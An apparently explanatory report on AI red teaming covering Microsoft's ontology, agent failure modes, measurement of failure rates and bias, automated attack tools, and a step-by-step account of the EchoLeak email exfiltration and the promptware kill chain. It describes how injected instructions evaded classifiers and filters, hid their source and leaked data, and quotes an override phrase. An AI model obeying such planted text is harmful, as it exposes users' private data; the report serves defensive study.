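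David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf. MITRE places SSRF under the same general weakness, CWE-441. The video server, like the email copilot, can reach things that the attacker cannot and acts on input the attacker supplied. The server is easier to fix, because a few lines of code can restrict it to approved addresses. A copilot whose purpose is to read whatever people send cannot be restricted to a list of approved sentences.

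MITRE's advice on CWE-1427 looks more optimistic, because MITRE rates the "sanitization" of user input (removing dangerous content) as highly effective. Its first example shows that this works when the input has a fixed format. An application asks the user for two CWE numbers and has a chatbot explain the difference, and an attacker follows the second number with an instruction to write a pirate poem. The developer can stop this by accepting only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and digits. The same check is impossible for emails, which can contain almost any text. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase the instruction in endless ways.

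In MITRE's second example, an application that tells jokes has a secret code in its system prompt, and a user gets the model to reveal it. MITRE first suggests adding an instruction to refuse such requests, which makes a leak less likely. It then suggests a better solution, keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which makes that leak impossible whatever the model outputs.

David C recommends the same approach for larger systems, which is to limit what the system can do with ordinary software and assume that an attacker may control the model. A discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista produced the simple rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A copilot reading a stranger's email would then be unable to search the user's mailbox, because a stranger should not be able to. The rule can also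 block something the user wants, such as a reply to the stranger that uses information from older messages. David C advises that if an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk or the restrictions, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues reach much the same practical conclusion. They advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information in that input. But they end more hopefully, by comparing the problem to the buffer overflows of the early 2000s. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a part of memory than it can hold, and an attacker may use the excess to run code. Developers have not eliminated these flaws but have largely contained them through several layers of defence. David C's argument is a reason to doubt the comparison, because computers can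 label regions of memory and refuse to run data as code, which gives the defences against buffer overflows a real boundary to enforce. For language models, most of that protection has to come from the surrounding software.

### Can a long enough prompt elicit anything?

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason why safety training cannot make jailbreaks impossible. They write that for any output a model has a nonzero probability of generating, there is a sufficiently long prompt that will elicit it. The paper they cite, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) by Wolf and colleagues, proves a narrower claim.

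Wolf and colleagues prove their result for kinds of behaviour, such as being offensive, rather than for every possible text. They treat the model as a mixture of two parts, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Safety training can make the weight of the bad part very small. The proof assumes that the two parts produce recognisably different text. Each sentence in the prompt that is more typical of the bad part then shifts some weight towards it, just as evidence changes a probability under Bayes' theorem.

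An example with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million, and every sentence the attacker adds is twice as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one, so each sentence doubles the odds in favour of the bad part. After 20 sentences the two parts are about equally likely, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. After 30, the odds are more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad part. If better training cut the initial weight to one in a billion, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences to reach the same odds.

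The result shows that a prompt exists but does not provide a practical way to find it, and the prompt might be longer than the model can accept. A real model may not behave like a mixture of two distinct parts, and if training removed the bad behaviour completely, the result would not apply. The result also concerns only the model. A filter outside the model could still block the output, and no prompt can make a copilot send email if it lacks permission to do so.

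Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite experimental support for the claim. They conclude that training makes a jailbreak harder but not impossible, so developers should try to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker. This argument does not depend on the theorem, because it would hold even if the mixture described real models poorly, as long as developers could not prove that their training had removed every route to a harmful output.

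### How agents fail

The ontology describes one finding at a time. Microsoft also publishes a list of the ways AI agents tend to fail, which a team can consult before it has any findings.

For the first version, published in April 2025, Microsoft's red team listed failures from its own tests of agents, asked groups across the company to review the list, and interviewed outside practitioners. The team separated security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from those already known in other AI systems. The failures unique to agents included agent compromise, injection, impersonation and flow manipulation, which affect how agents work and communicate with each other. The already known failures included bias, indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning, all of which can matter more in an agent.

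In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to store a malicious instruction that it later recalls and follows. Microsoft used this method to steal data in a case study. Suggested mitigations include requiring approval from outside the agent for each change to its memory, limiting which components can use the memory, and controlling the format of its contents.

Microsoft added seven failure modes in June 2026. By then, many agents used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools, and agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into finished products. Some of the new modes are named after attacks, others after flaws or results, so the last column below lists a suggested weakness that a red team could record for each. These suggestions are an interpretation, not Microsoft's wording.

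| Failure mode | What happens | Possible weakness entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plug-in, prompt template or other component contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | The product does not verify the component's source or inspect its text |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | The agent cannot reliably tell the user's goal from a planted one |
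| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it does not have | The agent that hands out the work does not check the claim |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Tiny text, off-screen elements or images carry instructions | The agent follows content that its user cannot see or would ignore |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later decisions | Safety controls check single steps but not the whole session |
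| MCP / plugin abuse | A malicious tool description or server inserts instructions, or overrides a trusted server | The product trusts tool descriptions and servers without checking them |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, the structure of its system prompt or other internal details | The product does not restrict access to these details |

Several of the weaknesses in the last column can be fixed with ordinary engineering. Microsoft recommends verifying the source of plug-ins before installation, pinning their versions so that they do not change unnoticed, and giving each agent an identity that others can check cryptographically. Goal hijacking and visual attacks are harder to prevent because both depend on the model's difficulty in separating instructions from data.

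The failures that Microsoft's testers met most often were mainly ones already listed in the first version. Human approval often failed as a safeguard. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, and testers often combined them because one successful injection can plant an instruction that affects later sessions. Of the new modes, session context contamination was highly effective and hard to detect. Capability disclosure made many of the most damaging attacks possible, and testers often obtained details of a system's capabilities just by asking.

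Whether capability disclosure is a weakness or only a minor embarrassment depends on the product. If a simple chatbot reveals its system prompt, Microsoft considers the damage mostly reputational, but an agent's internal details can show an attacker which tools to misuse. According to a vulnerability record published by CIRCL for a product called REMS, logged-in users who ask in the right way can get the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions, which helps them write further injections.

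Microsoft has published little evidence for these frequencies. Its June 2026 report draws on twelve months of tests but describes the results in phrases such as "very high frequency" and does not give counts or the number of systems tested. Readers cannot tell whether a frequent failure affected most of the agents or came up repeatedly in a few. Microsoft also writes that the tests falsified some of its earlier predictions but does not say which. The list is useful for deciding what to test, as Microsoft recommends, but a company could not use it to estimate its own risk.

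### Repair, retest and repeat

In the video case, engineers could replace the faulty component and check that the malicious file no longer worked. Fixes for a model's weaknesses can seldom be confirmed so clearly, which is why Microsoft's team also uses break-fix cycles. The red team attacks the system, the developers mitigate the weaknesses it finds, and they repeat the cycle until the system withstands a wide range of attacks.

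Microsoft used this method for the safety training of its Phi-3 language models. One round would have been risky because a mitigation may stop only the exact attack that the testers reported. It can also introduce a new problem, as when a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests starts to refuse harmless ones.

Developers cannot easily predict how far a repair will extend. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the later Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models had been trained to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks only in English, but both behaviours carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. In the image case, however, refusals did not carry over from typed text to text in a picture. A retest should therefore include variations on the original attack, such as another language or type of input.

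Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that "purple teaming", in which attack and defence continue side by side, may make attacks harder than a single round of red teaming would. A model that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against the next one, so developers have to decide when further rounds are no longer worth the effort. That decision depends on what an attacker could gain from the product.

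The decision is also no longer valid once the product changes. MITRE advises developers to test again whenever they adopt a new model or update the weights of the old one. Earlier results describe the previous system, even if the rest of the application is unchanged. MITRE also advises running each test several times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

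## The impact: planning from harm and estimating how often it happens

A retest shows a product team whether an attack still works. To decide how urgently to fix the problem, the team also needs to know what harm the attack could do and how often that harm would happen. The ontology has an entry for the harm, called the impact, but none for its likelihood.

### Outputs and harms

Bullwinkel and colleagues divide impacts into security and safety. Security impacts include stealing data, altering it, collecting stored passwords and making an AI service unavailable. Safety impacts come from illegal or harmful content, such as hate speech, child abuse material, and content about violence or self-harm. The red team relies on MITRE's catalogues for security impacts and works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define the categories of safety impacts.

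Testers find it easier to agree on the severity of a security impact. For example, Microsoft's rules for handling reported flaws, *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, rate a prompt injection by its result. It is "Critical" if an attacker can steal another user's data without the victim doing anything, and "Important" if the victim has to click. On that scale, the scammer's link would rate lower than the hidden image that sends data out by itself, although both attacks exploit the same weakness.

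Microsoft gives no severity rating to reports of hateful, sexual or biased content. It decides only whether they are in scope for investigation, considering how detailed the model's response is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system. A company that relied on Microsoft's severity ratings alone could not rank a finding that its chatbot encourages self-harm.

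Bullwinkel and colleagues also don't clearly distinguish what a system produces from the harm that follows. One of their examples of an impact is the "generation of harmful content", which is an output. Of the whitepaper's five case studies, only the scam and the distressed user have impact entries that describe harm to a particular person. The table below separates output from harm for four of the cases. The last two columns are an interpretation, not the team's wording.

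| Case | What testers can observe | Harm that could follow | What has to happen in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions across an image | The model explains how to do something illegal | Someone commits a crime with its help | A reader acts on the explanation, and it works |
| User in distress | The chatbot gives a poor reply | The user's condition gets worse | The user believes the reply or acts on it |
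| Secretary and boss | The generator usually gives each role to the same gender | People's stereotypes grow stronger | Many people see the images and are influenced by them |
| Video server | The server reveals details of internal resources | An attacker reads or changes confidential data | The attacker finds something valuable within reach |

Testers can measure a model's output in a laboratory, but to measure the harm they usually need experiments with people or data from the released product. The steps between the output and the harm also give developers places to intervene. For example, if the model writes an illegal explanation, a filter that blocks it prevents the harm.

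### Starting from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start planning from the impact, although the whitepaper's diagram puts it last. The team first chooses a harm that could realistically follow from the product, then works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The researchers argue that this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of attacks, because each test then relates to a real risk.

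Microsoft's 2026 guidance on threat modelling also starts from what a team wants to protect, including users' trust and the correctness of the system's answers. Microsoft believes that teams often protect these too little, even though failures there do the most lasting damage. It also advises teams to decide early which actions the system should never take, whatever the benefit.

The assistant that summarises patient records shows how this planning works. A team that started from a list of attacks might try jailbreaks first and discover that a doctor can make the assistant swear, which would be of little use to a hospital. Suppose the team instead starts with a patient who receives a drug to which they are allergic. For the assistant to contribute to this, its summary has to leave out the allergy or deny that there is one, and the doctor has to rely on the summary. The team can then list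 ways for the summary to go wrong:

1. The record is long, the allergy appears once in an old letter, and the model leaves it out.
2. A later note wrongly says "no known allergies", and the model follows that note.
3. The letter is a scanned page that the software never passes to the model.
4. Someone plants an instruction in a referral letter telling the model not to mention allergies.

Only the fourth path needs an attacker, and the third would occur even with a perfect model. A jailbreak test would miss the first three. To test them, the team can write fictional records that contain an allergy, vary where it appears, request many summaries of each record and count how many leave it out.

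All four paths also depend on the doctor relying on the summary. If the hospital keeps a reliable list of allergies, the product can display it beside the summary without passing it through the model. This would reduce the danger from every path, including any the team has not thought of.

A different harm leads to different tests. If the team starts with a stranger reading a patient's record, it has to check who can open which records and whether the assistant can send data out. Displaying the allergy list would not prevent this harm.

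The method works only for harms that someone has thought of, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that harms are often hard to anticipate. They also value red teaming for discovering new kinds of harm, so a team should leave some time to test without a particular harm in mind.

### A secretary and a boss

The whitepaper's fourth case study starts from a harm that can occur without an attacker. Microsoft's team wanted to know whether an image generator reinforced gender stereotypes.

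| Part | Entry in the gender-bias case |
|---|---|
| System | A text-to-image generator |
| Actor | An average user |
| TTPs | Access to the model through its programming interface; prompts that describe people without giving their gender |
| Weakness | Model bias |
| Impact | Content that may exacerbate gender-based biases and stereotypes |

The testers wrote prompts that described people in common situations without specifying their gender. One prompt asked for a secretary standing in a conference room and talking to a seated boss. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled by hand the gender of the people in the images. Bullwinkel and colleagues published four of the images but no counts, so readers cannot tell how strong the bias was.

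A single image of a male boss with a female secretary is unremarkable, and so is the reverse. The failure is that the model produces one arrangement far more often than the other, which testers can see only by repeating the prompt. In a jailbreak test, by contrast, one harmful reply is enough to show that the model can fail.

Later studies do give counts. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. With each version, they made 100 images for each of 20 occupations, using five gender-neutral prompts per occupation. Of the 8,000 images, 76.4% showed men. The share rose from 77.0% in the oldest version to 81.0% in the third, then fell to 70.1% in the newest.

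The real workforce does not explain this result. In the US figures that Gupta and Brown used, women make up about half of the workers in these 20 occupations, with each occupation weighted equally. Women hold 48% of jobs in science, for example, but appeared in only 1% to 18% of the images of scientists, depending on the version. They hold 74% of the teaching jobs in the comparison, but one version showed women in 17% of its images of teachers.

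For some occupations, the result of a bias test depends on what the tester considers fair. Women make up 87% of nurses in the same US figures, so a generator that matched the workforce would fail a test that expected equal numbers of men and women. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) applied the equal-numbers test to 30 professions, using 50 images per profession from each model. More than 110 of the 120 combinations of profession and model were significantly skewed. Some of those could still be close to the real workforce, so a red team's record should include the standard it used.

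Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 3,200 images with two newer commercial generators, using four phrases that name no gender or occupation. GPT Image 1.5 produced men in 99.2% of its images of "a human being" but in only 27.5% of its images of "someone". Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced women in 93.7% of all its images. Two testers who each tried one phrase on one generator could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

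Gupta and Brown, like Balestri, used software to label gender, which makes it practical to label thousands of images but adds errors. Gupta and Brown checked 50 of the labels by eye and agreed with 48. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. Even 87% would not explain a result as lopsided as theirs, but it could matter for an occupation with a nearly even split.

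### What fifty tries can show

Fifty images are enough to detect a strong bias but not to measure it precisely. If 35 of 50 bosses were men, the true share could plausibly be between 56% and 81%. The testers could conclude that the generator favoured men, but they could not tell whether a new version that produced 32 men was an improvement.

With 100 images per occupation, Gupta and Brown narrow the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way, and they treat the 16 results nearest to an even split as only indicative. They also report that newer versions are more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but they had only 20 images for each wording. With so few images, chance alone can make the share of men vary by about 11 points between wordings when the true split is even, so the apparent increase in sensitivity could be partly noise.

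Detecting rare failures takes far more tries. Suppose a tester sends a prompt 50 times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, meaning that a higher failure rate would produce 50 clean tries less than 5% of the time. A product that received 10,000 of these requests a day could still fail about 580 times a day.

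| Tries without a failure | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

These bounds apply only to the prompt and settings tested, so fifty tries without a failure using "a human being" would show little about the failure rate with "someone". The bounds also assume that the tries are independent and that the tester recognises every failure.

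An attack's success rate also depends on how many times it is tried. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier experiment in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. For each request, the first method's result was the most harmful of 392 responses, while the second method had only one response. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the 89% and 31% figures do not show which method is better.

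Simply repeating a request can rival a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model scored 88%, although that study judged success with a different system.

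A finding is much more useful if it includes the number of tries as well as the number of failures. Engineers can compare "The model gave harmful advice in 3 of 50 tries" with the result of a retest. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming is meant as an "existence proof", to show that a failure can happen. One example is enough for that, but not to show that one product is safer than another.

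### Should impact or likelihood come first?

A traditional way to rank risks is to multiply the harm each would do by its likelihood. Microsoft argues in its 2026 guidance that this does not work for products with an enormous number of users. A severe but unlikely failure gets a modest score, and the team feels pressure to dismiss it. But in a product with two billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens 2,000 times daily.

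Microsoft therefore uses impact to set priorities and likelihood to choose the response. Every threat needs a plan, however unlikely it is, and severe failures need attention even if they are rare. People may be able to review rare failures by hand, but frequent ones need automatic controls.

The example of scale is a weaker argument against multiplying harm by likelihood than it first appears. Suppose one failure does 1,000 units of harm and happens once in a million interactions, while another does one unit and happens once in a thousand. At two billion interactions a day, the first happens 2,000 times and the second two million times. Each does two million units of harm a day, so multiplication ranks them equally. The false comfort comes from considering the likelihood of failure in a single interaction instead of the number of failures in a day.

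There are better reasons to put impact first. A red team seldom knows how likely a failure is. Fifty tries without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in 20 or one in a million, so a score based on that rate could be wrong by a factor of 50,000. The likelihood also changes when someone is trying to cause the failure. A sentence that makes a chatbot reveal private data might come up once in a million ordinary conversations, but an attacker who knows it can type it every time. Finally, multiplying likelihood by impact allows many small harms to equal one large one, which is hard to accept when the large one is a death.

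Ranking by impact alone also has drawbacks. A single stereotyped image does little harm, so the gender-bias case would stay below every severe failure on the list, even if the generator made millions of such images. A team with 20 severe failures and time to fix five also needs a way to choose among them, and an obvious one is to compare how many people each would affect.

When Microsoft rates reported flaws, it also considers how easy they are to exploit. In *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter guide for organisations, it tells teams to assess both impact and likelihood when they plan a response. A team can sensibly combine the two by using severity to decide which failures to investigate, then using the expected number of failures to choose among those of similar severity. The team should express that number as a range, since 50 tries are too few for a more exact estimate.

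The ontology does not prompt testers to collect the figures needed to estimate how often a harm happens. Bullwinkel and colleagues recognise that after finding a prompt that produces harmful content, a team may not know how likely that prompt or a similar one is to do so again. But none of their five case studies reports a failure rate. A tester could add the numbers of tries and failures to the procedure, and a product team could then multiply the failure rate by the number of such requests it expects.

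### Who decides what counts as a failure

Estimating a failure rate requires judging whether each reply is a failure. People can consider how a reply might come across in different situations, which is especially important in conversations like those with the distressed user. This work also exposes them to a lot of disturbing material, so Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teams to let testers step away when they need to and to support their mental health.

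Some replies need to be assessed by an expert. A tester without medical training could easily approve a patient summary that contained a plausible but dangerous dose. In several operations, Microsoft's team brought in specialists to assess content that neither the testers nor a language model could judge. The whitepaper lists medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction as fields where such specialists are necessary.

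Language models can score replies in far greater numbers. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that they work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. But Chouldechova and colleagues show that a model's mistakes as a judge can create an apparent difference between two equally safe systems. The rate it reports is:

reported rate = (share of real failures it catches × true rate) + (share of safe replies it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

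Suppose two systems both fail on half of the requests. On the first, the judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 30% of the safe replies, so the measured failure rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors cause the difference between the two rates.

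Chouldechova and colleagues cite research in which two automated judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made the same error with other models. They recommend checking the judge separately on each system, and on each attack method when comparing methods.

A badly chosen test gives misleading results even if the judge is perfect. The 160 "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues sent to Llama 2 included one for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it has done nothing wrong, so some of the successes in that experiment were not safety failures.

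### What automation adds

Microsoft's tool PyRIT automates the attack as well as the scoring. A tester sets an objective and selects prompts, which converters can rewrite, for example by encoding them in base64. PyRIT sends the prompts to the product, and a scorer assesses the replies. In some strategies, another model, which may be uncensored, uses the scores to write the next attempt. One such strategy, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, explores several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the rest.

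This lets a team try more kinds of attack and repeat each one often enough to estimate how likely it is to work. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with their move from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. They still rely on people to choose which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm.

PyRIT's users still have to choose and combine its parts in code. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that does this work. A tester describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects the attacks, writes and runs the code, and reports the results.

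In a demonstration, the agent attacked Llama Scout, a language model from Meta. It pursued 68 goals covering harmful content and unfair treatment of particular groups. It used three attack strategies and tried prompts both unchanged and rewritten in four ways, such as in another language or as a role-play. In about three hours, it carried out 674 attacks made up of 7,727 trials, and nobody wrote any code by hand.

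Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85%, or 573 "findings" from the 674 attacks. But they class only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, with another 20 as partial compliance and the remaining 253 as refusals. Since only 101 attacks produced no finding, at least 152 refusals must have counted towards the 85%. Exactly 152 findings have the severity rating "Low", the second lowest of five, so the system probably counted replies with low scores as successes even when the model had refused.

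Two strategies have success rates of 100% and the third has 96%, but the overall rate is 85%. An overall rate cannot be lower than the rate for every strategy, so the study must have counted the successes for each strategy in another way, perhaps by goal. Each attack also involved more than 11 trials on average, so none of these percentages is the chance that a single prompt will work.

Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can exaggerate a failure, and their platform lets people correct the scores. However, they do not report how often people agreed with the scores in this exercise. The severity ratings depend on the type of goal and how fully the target model complied. A ransomware program could therefore rate as "Critical" whether or not it worked, so the 232 critical findings measure the model's output more than the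 likely harm.

All three authors work for Dreadnode, the company behind the platform, and Dheekonda also co-wrote Microsoft's whitepaper. They claim that the agent shortens red teaming from weeks to hours, but they don't compare it with a human team doing the same exercise. They acknowledge that they used a limited set of attacks and that a full assessment would take days. To support automation, they cite a study, co-written by Pearce and Landers, of 214,271 attempts to solve 30 security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

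The demonstration shows that an agent can quickly produce many apparent failures, but people still have to check them before engineers spend time on repairs. Reviewing the 401 apparent jailbreaks at three minutes each would take one person about 20 hours, nearly seven times as long as the agent took to run the whole exercise.

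## One email attack described in four schemes

Security teams can describe attacks with schemes other than Microsoft's ontology, and the differences are easiest to see in a single example. EchoLeak is a useful example because it affected a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and its discoverers published a detailed account. It works much like the scammer's email in the whitepaper, except that the victim doesn't have to click anything.

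### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and adding relevant results to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Outsiders cannot use an organisation's Copilot, but they can email its employees, and Copilot may retrieve those emails when answering their questions.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, used this opening to get data out:

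1. The attacker sends an employee a long email with sections on everyday subjects, such as taking leave, and puts the same instructions in each section. Covering many subjects makes Copilot more likely to retrieve the email.
2. The instructions appear to address the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts lets the email through.
3. The employee later asks Copilot about one of the subjects. Copilot adds the email to the prompt, and the model follows the instructions by putting the most sensitive information it can see into the web address of an image.
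4. Copilot's output filter normally removes links to outside websites, but it misses this one because the attacker has used a less common way of writing links.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved addresses, so the link points to an approved Microsoft Teams service. That service contacts the attacker's server, and the stolen data arrives as part of the address.

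The email also includes an instruction to its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot does not name it as a source. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, their case study of the attack, that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

The employee still has to ask Copilot something that brings up the email, even though the attack is called "zero-click". Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects but gives no success rate. What the attacker can get also depends on the question, because the model can pass on only what is in its context. The context includes the conversation so far, any files Copilot has fetched, and details such as the user's name.

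Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application that causes concrete damage. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the novelty. Willison's (2025) blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* takes its title from Ravia's account but describes the attack as an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. He attributes all of them to systems that combine access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. The two descriptions can both be right, because stealing data through a link was an old method, but Aim Labs found a way to do it without a click and past several safeguards.

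Willison's explanation suggests that fixing one such flaw will not prevent others. In June 2026, Microsoft announced another flaw in the same product that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026).

### How severe it was, and whether anyone was harmed

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record of the flaw, lists two scores on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of vulnerabilities, with a maximum of 10. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both organisations judged that the attacker needs no account, that the victim does not have to do anything, and that the loss of confidentiality is serious.

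The scores differ because of two other judgements. Microsoft decided that the flaw let an attacker affect something beyond the vulnerable component and make some unauthorised changes to data. The database's analysts decided that it allowed neither. Changing only the judgement about the component would raise their score to 8.6. That judgement depends on whether Copilot and the files it can search count as separate components, because only then does the attack cross from one to the other.

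Nobody has reported a victim. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and announced the flaw on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said attackers had not exploited it. Three days after the announcement, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. An employee would have had little chance of noticing the theft, so the conclusion that no attack occurred depends heavily on what Microsoft could see in its own records.

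### EchoLeak in Microsoft's ontology

The entries below are an interpretation, not Microsoft's wording.

| Part | Entry for EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| System | Microsoft 365 Copilot, including the mail and files it searches, its input and output filters, the browser page and the Teams service |
| Actor | An outsider with adversarial intent, who can email an employee but cannot use the company's Copilot |
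| TTPs | Initial access through an indirect prompt injection; defense evasion by disguising the instructions and the link; collection of sensitive data by the model; exfiltration through a request for an image. The procedure is the five steps above |
| Weakness | The model does not reliably separate instructions from data; Copilot puts outsiders' emails in the same prompt as internal files; the output filter misses some links; an approved service passes requests on to unapproved addresses |
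| Impact | Disclosure of confidential data in Copilot's context, with no known victims |

The ontology describes this attack well, mainly because it can link one attack to several weaknesses. Three of the four weaknesses here are flaws in the surrounding software, which engineers can change without retraining the model.

Some of these repairs would protect Copilot better than others. Closing the route through Teams would stop this version of the attack, but Aim Labs had already found another route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files. That one required the employee to accept an invitation. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outsiders' emails away from internal files, which would block both routes. They accept that this would make Copilot less useful because, for example, it could no longer compare a customer's email with the company's copy of the contract.

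Ravia proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for the flaw that this separation would address, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that precise names lead to precise defences, as when engineers distinguished stack overflows from other buffer overflows and developed a specific protection against stack overflows. The ontology would divide his term into a technique, telling the model to look for secrets outside the email, and a weakness, Copilot's failure to prevent this.

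The official codes for the weakness are much less precise. GCVE lists EchoLeak under CWE-74, for injection in general. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, uses the narrower CWE-77, for command injection, and Microsoft chose CWE-77 again for the Copilot flaw of June 2026. Neither code is CWE-1427, the code for prompt injection, which MITRE had introduced before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak. A search for CWE-1427 would therefore miss one of the best-known prompt injections.

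### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the term "prompt injection" now covers too many different attacks. Some injected prompts now behave like malware, because they can stay in a system, spread to others or receive new instructions. Brodt and colleagues call such prompts "promptware" and divide their attacks into seven stages, adapting the cyber kill chain that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. Dividing an attack into stages helps defenders see where they could stop it.

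| Stage | What happens | Entry for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Malicious instructions enter the model's context | An email |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse | Copilot automatically mixes the email with internal data |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt finds out what the application can reach | None |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one exchange | The email stays in the mailbox, where Copilot can retrieve it again |
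| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to a prompt already in place | None |
| Lateral movement | The prompt spreads to other agents, users or applications | None |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Data leaves without a click |

Brodt and colleagues count four stages for EchoLeak, but two are doubtful and would not count under stricter definitions. They define privilege escalation as jailbreaking, and nothing in Ravia's account suggests that the model first refused and then gave in. They also note that initial access may be enough when the injected instructions ask for something the model would do anyway. The persistence entry is accurate, but the attacker did nothing extra to achieve it, since any email stays in a mailbox until someone deletes it.

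The kill chain also has no stage for evasion, which Brodt and colleagues treat as part of the other stages. Most of Aim Labs' ingenuity went into getting past the classifier, the link filter and the browser's restrictions. A record with seven short entries would leave out that work unless someone added it.

The kill chain is most useful for working out what an attacker might do next. A tester who had made Copilot leak one document might stop there, but the later stages point to further tests, such as whether the email could also make Copilot save it to memory or send copies of it to colleagues.

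Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on other products. In March 2024, researchers showed that a malicious email could make AI email assistants copy the email into outgoing messages, which then infected the recipients' assistants. In October 2024, a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly fetch new commands from a web page. Microsoft's testers could record persistence and lateral movement with ATLAS's tactics, but a list of seven stages is quicker to work through than one of sixteen tactics.

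Brodt and colleagues also sorted published defences by the attack stage they counter. They found many against injection and jailbreaking, three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. Every defence they classed as preventing attacks, rather than making them less likely, noticeably restricted what the product could do. The separation Reddy and Gujral recommend for Copilot has the same drawback.

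### Counting stages in 36 cases

To show that real products face such attacks, Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Their abstract says that at least 21 of the attacks pass through four or more stages, but their introduction says at least 15. Counting the rows of their table gives 22, of which 13 have four stages and nine have five. None has six or seven. The figure of 15 is correct for the cases from 2025 and January 2026 alone.

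Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown steadily more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 since then. The average rose from 2.7 stages in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 since. Most of that rise came between 2023, which has only three cases, and 2024, and the later increase is small enough to be chance. No later case has had more stages than the email worm of March 2024, which had five.

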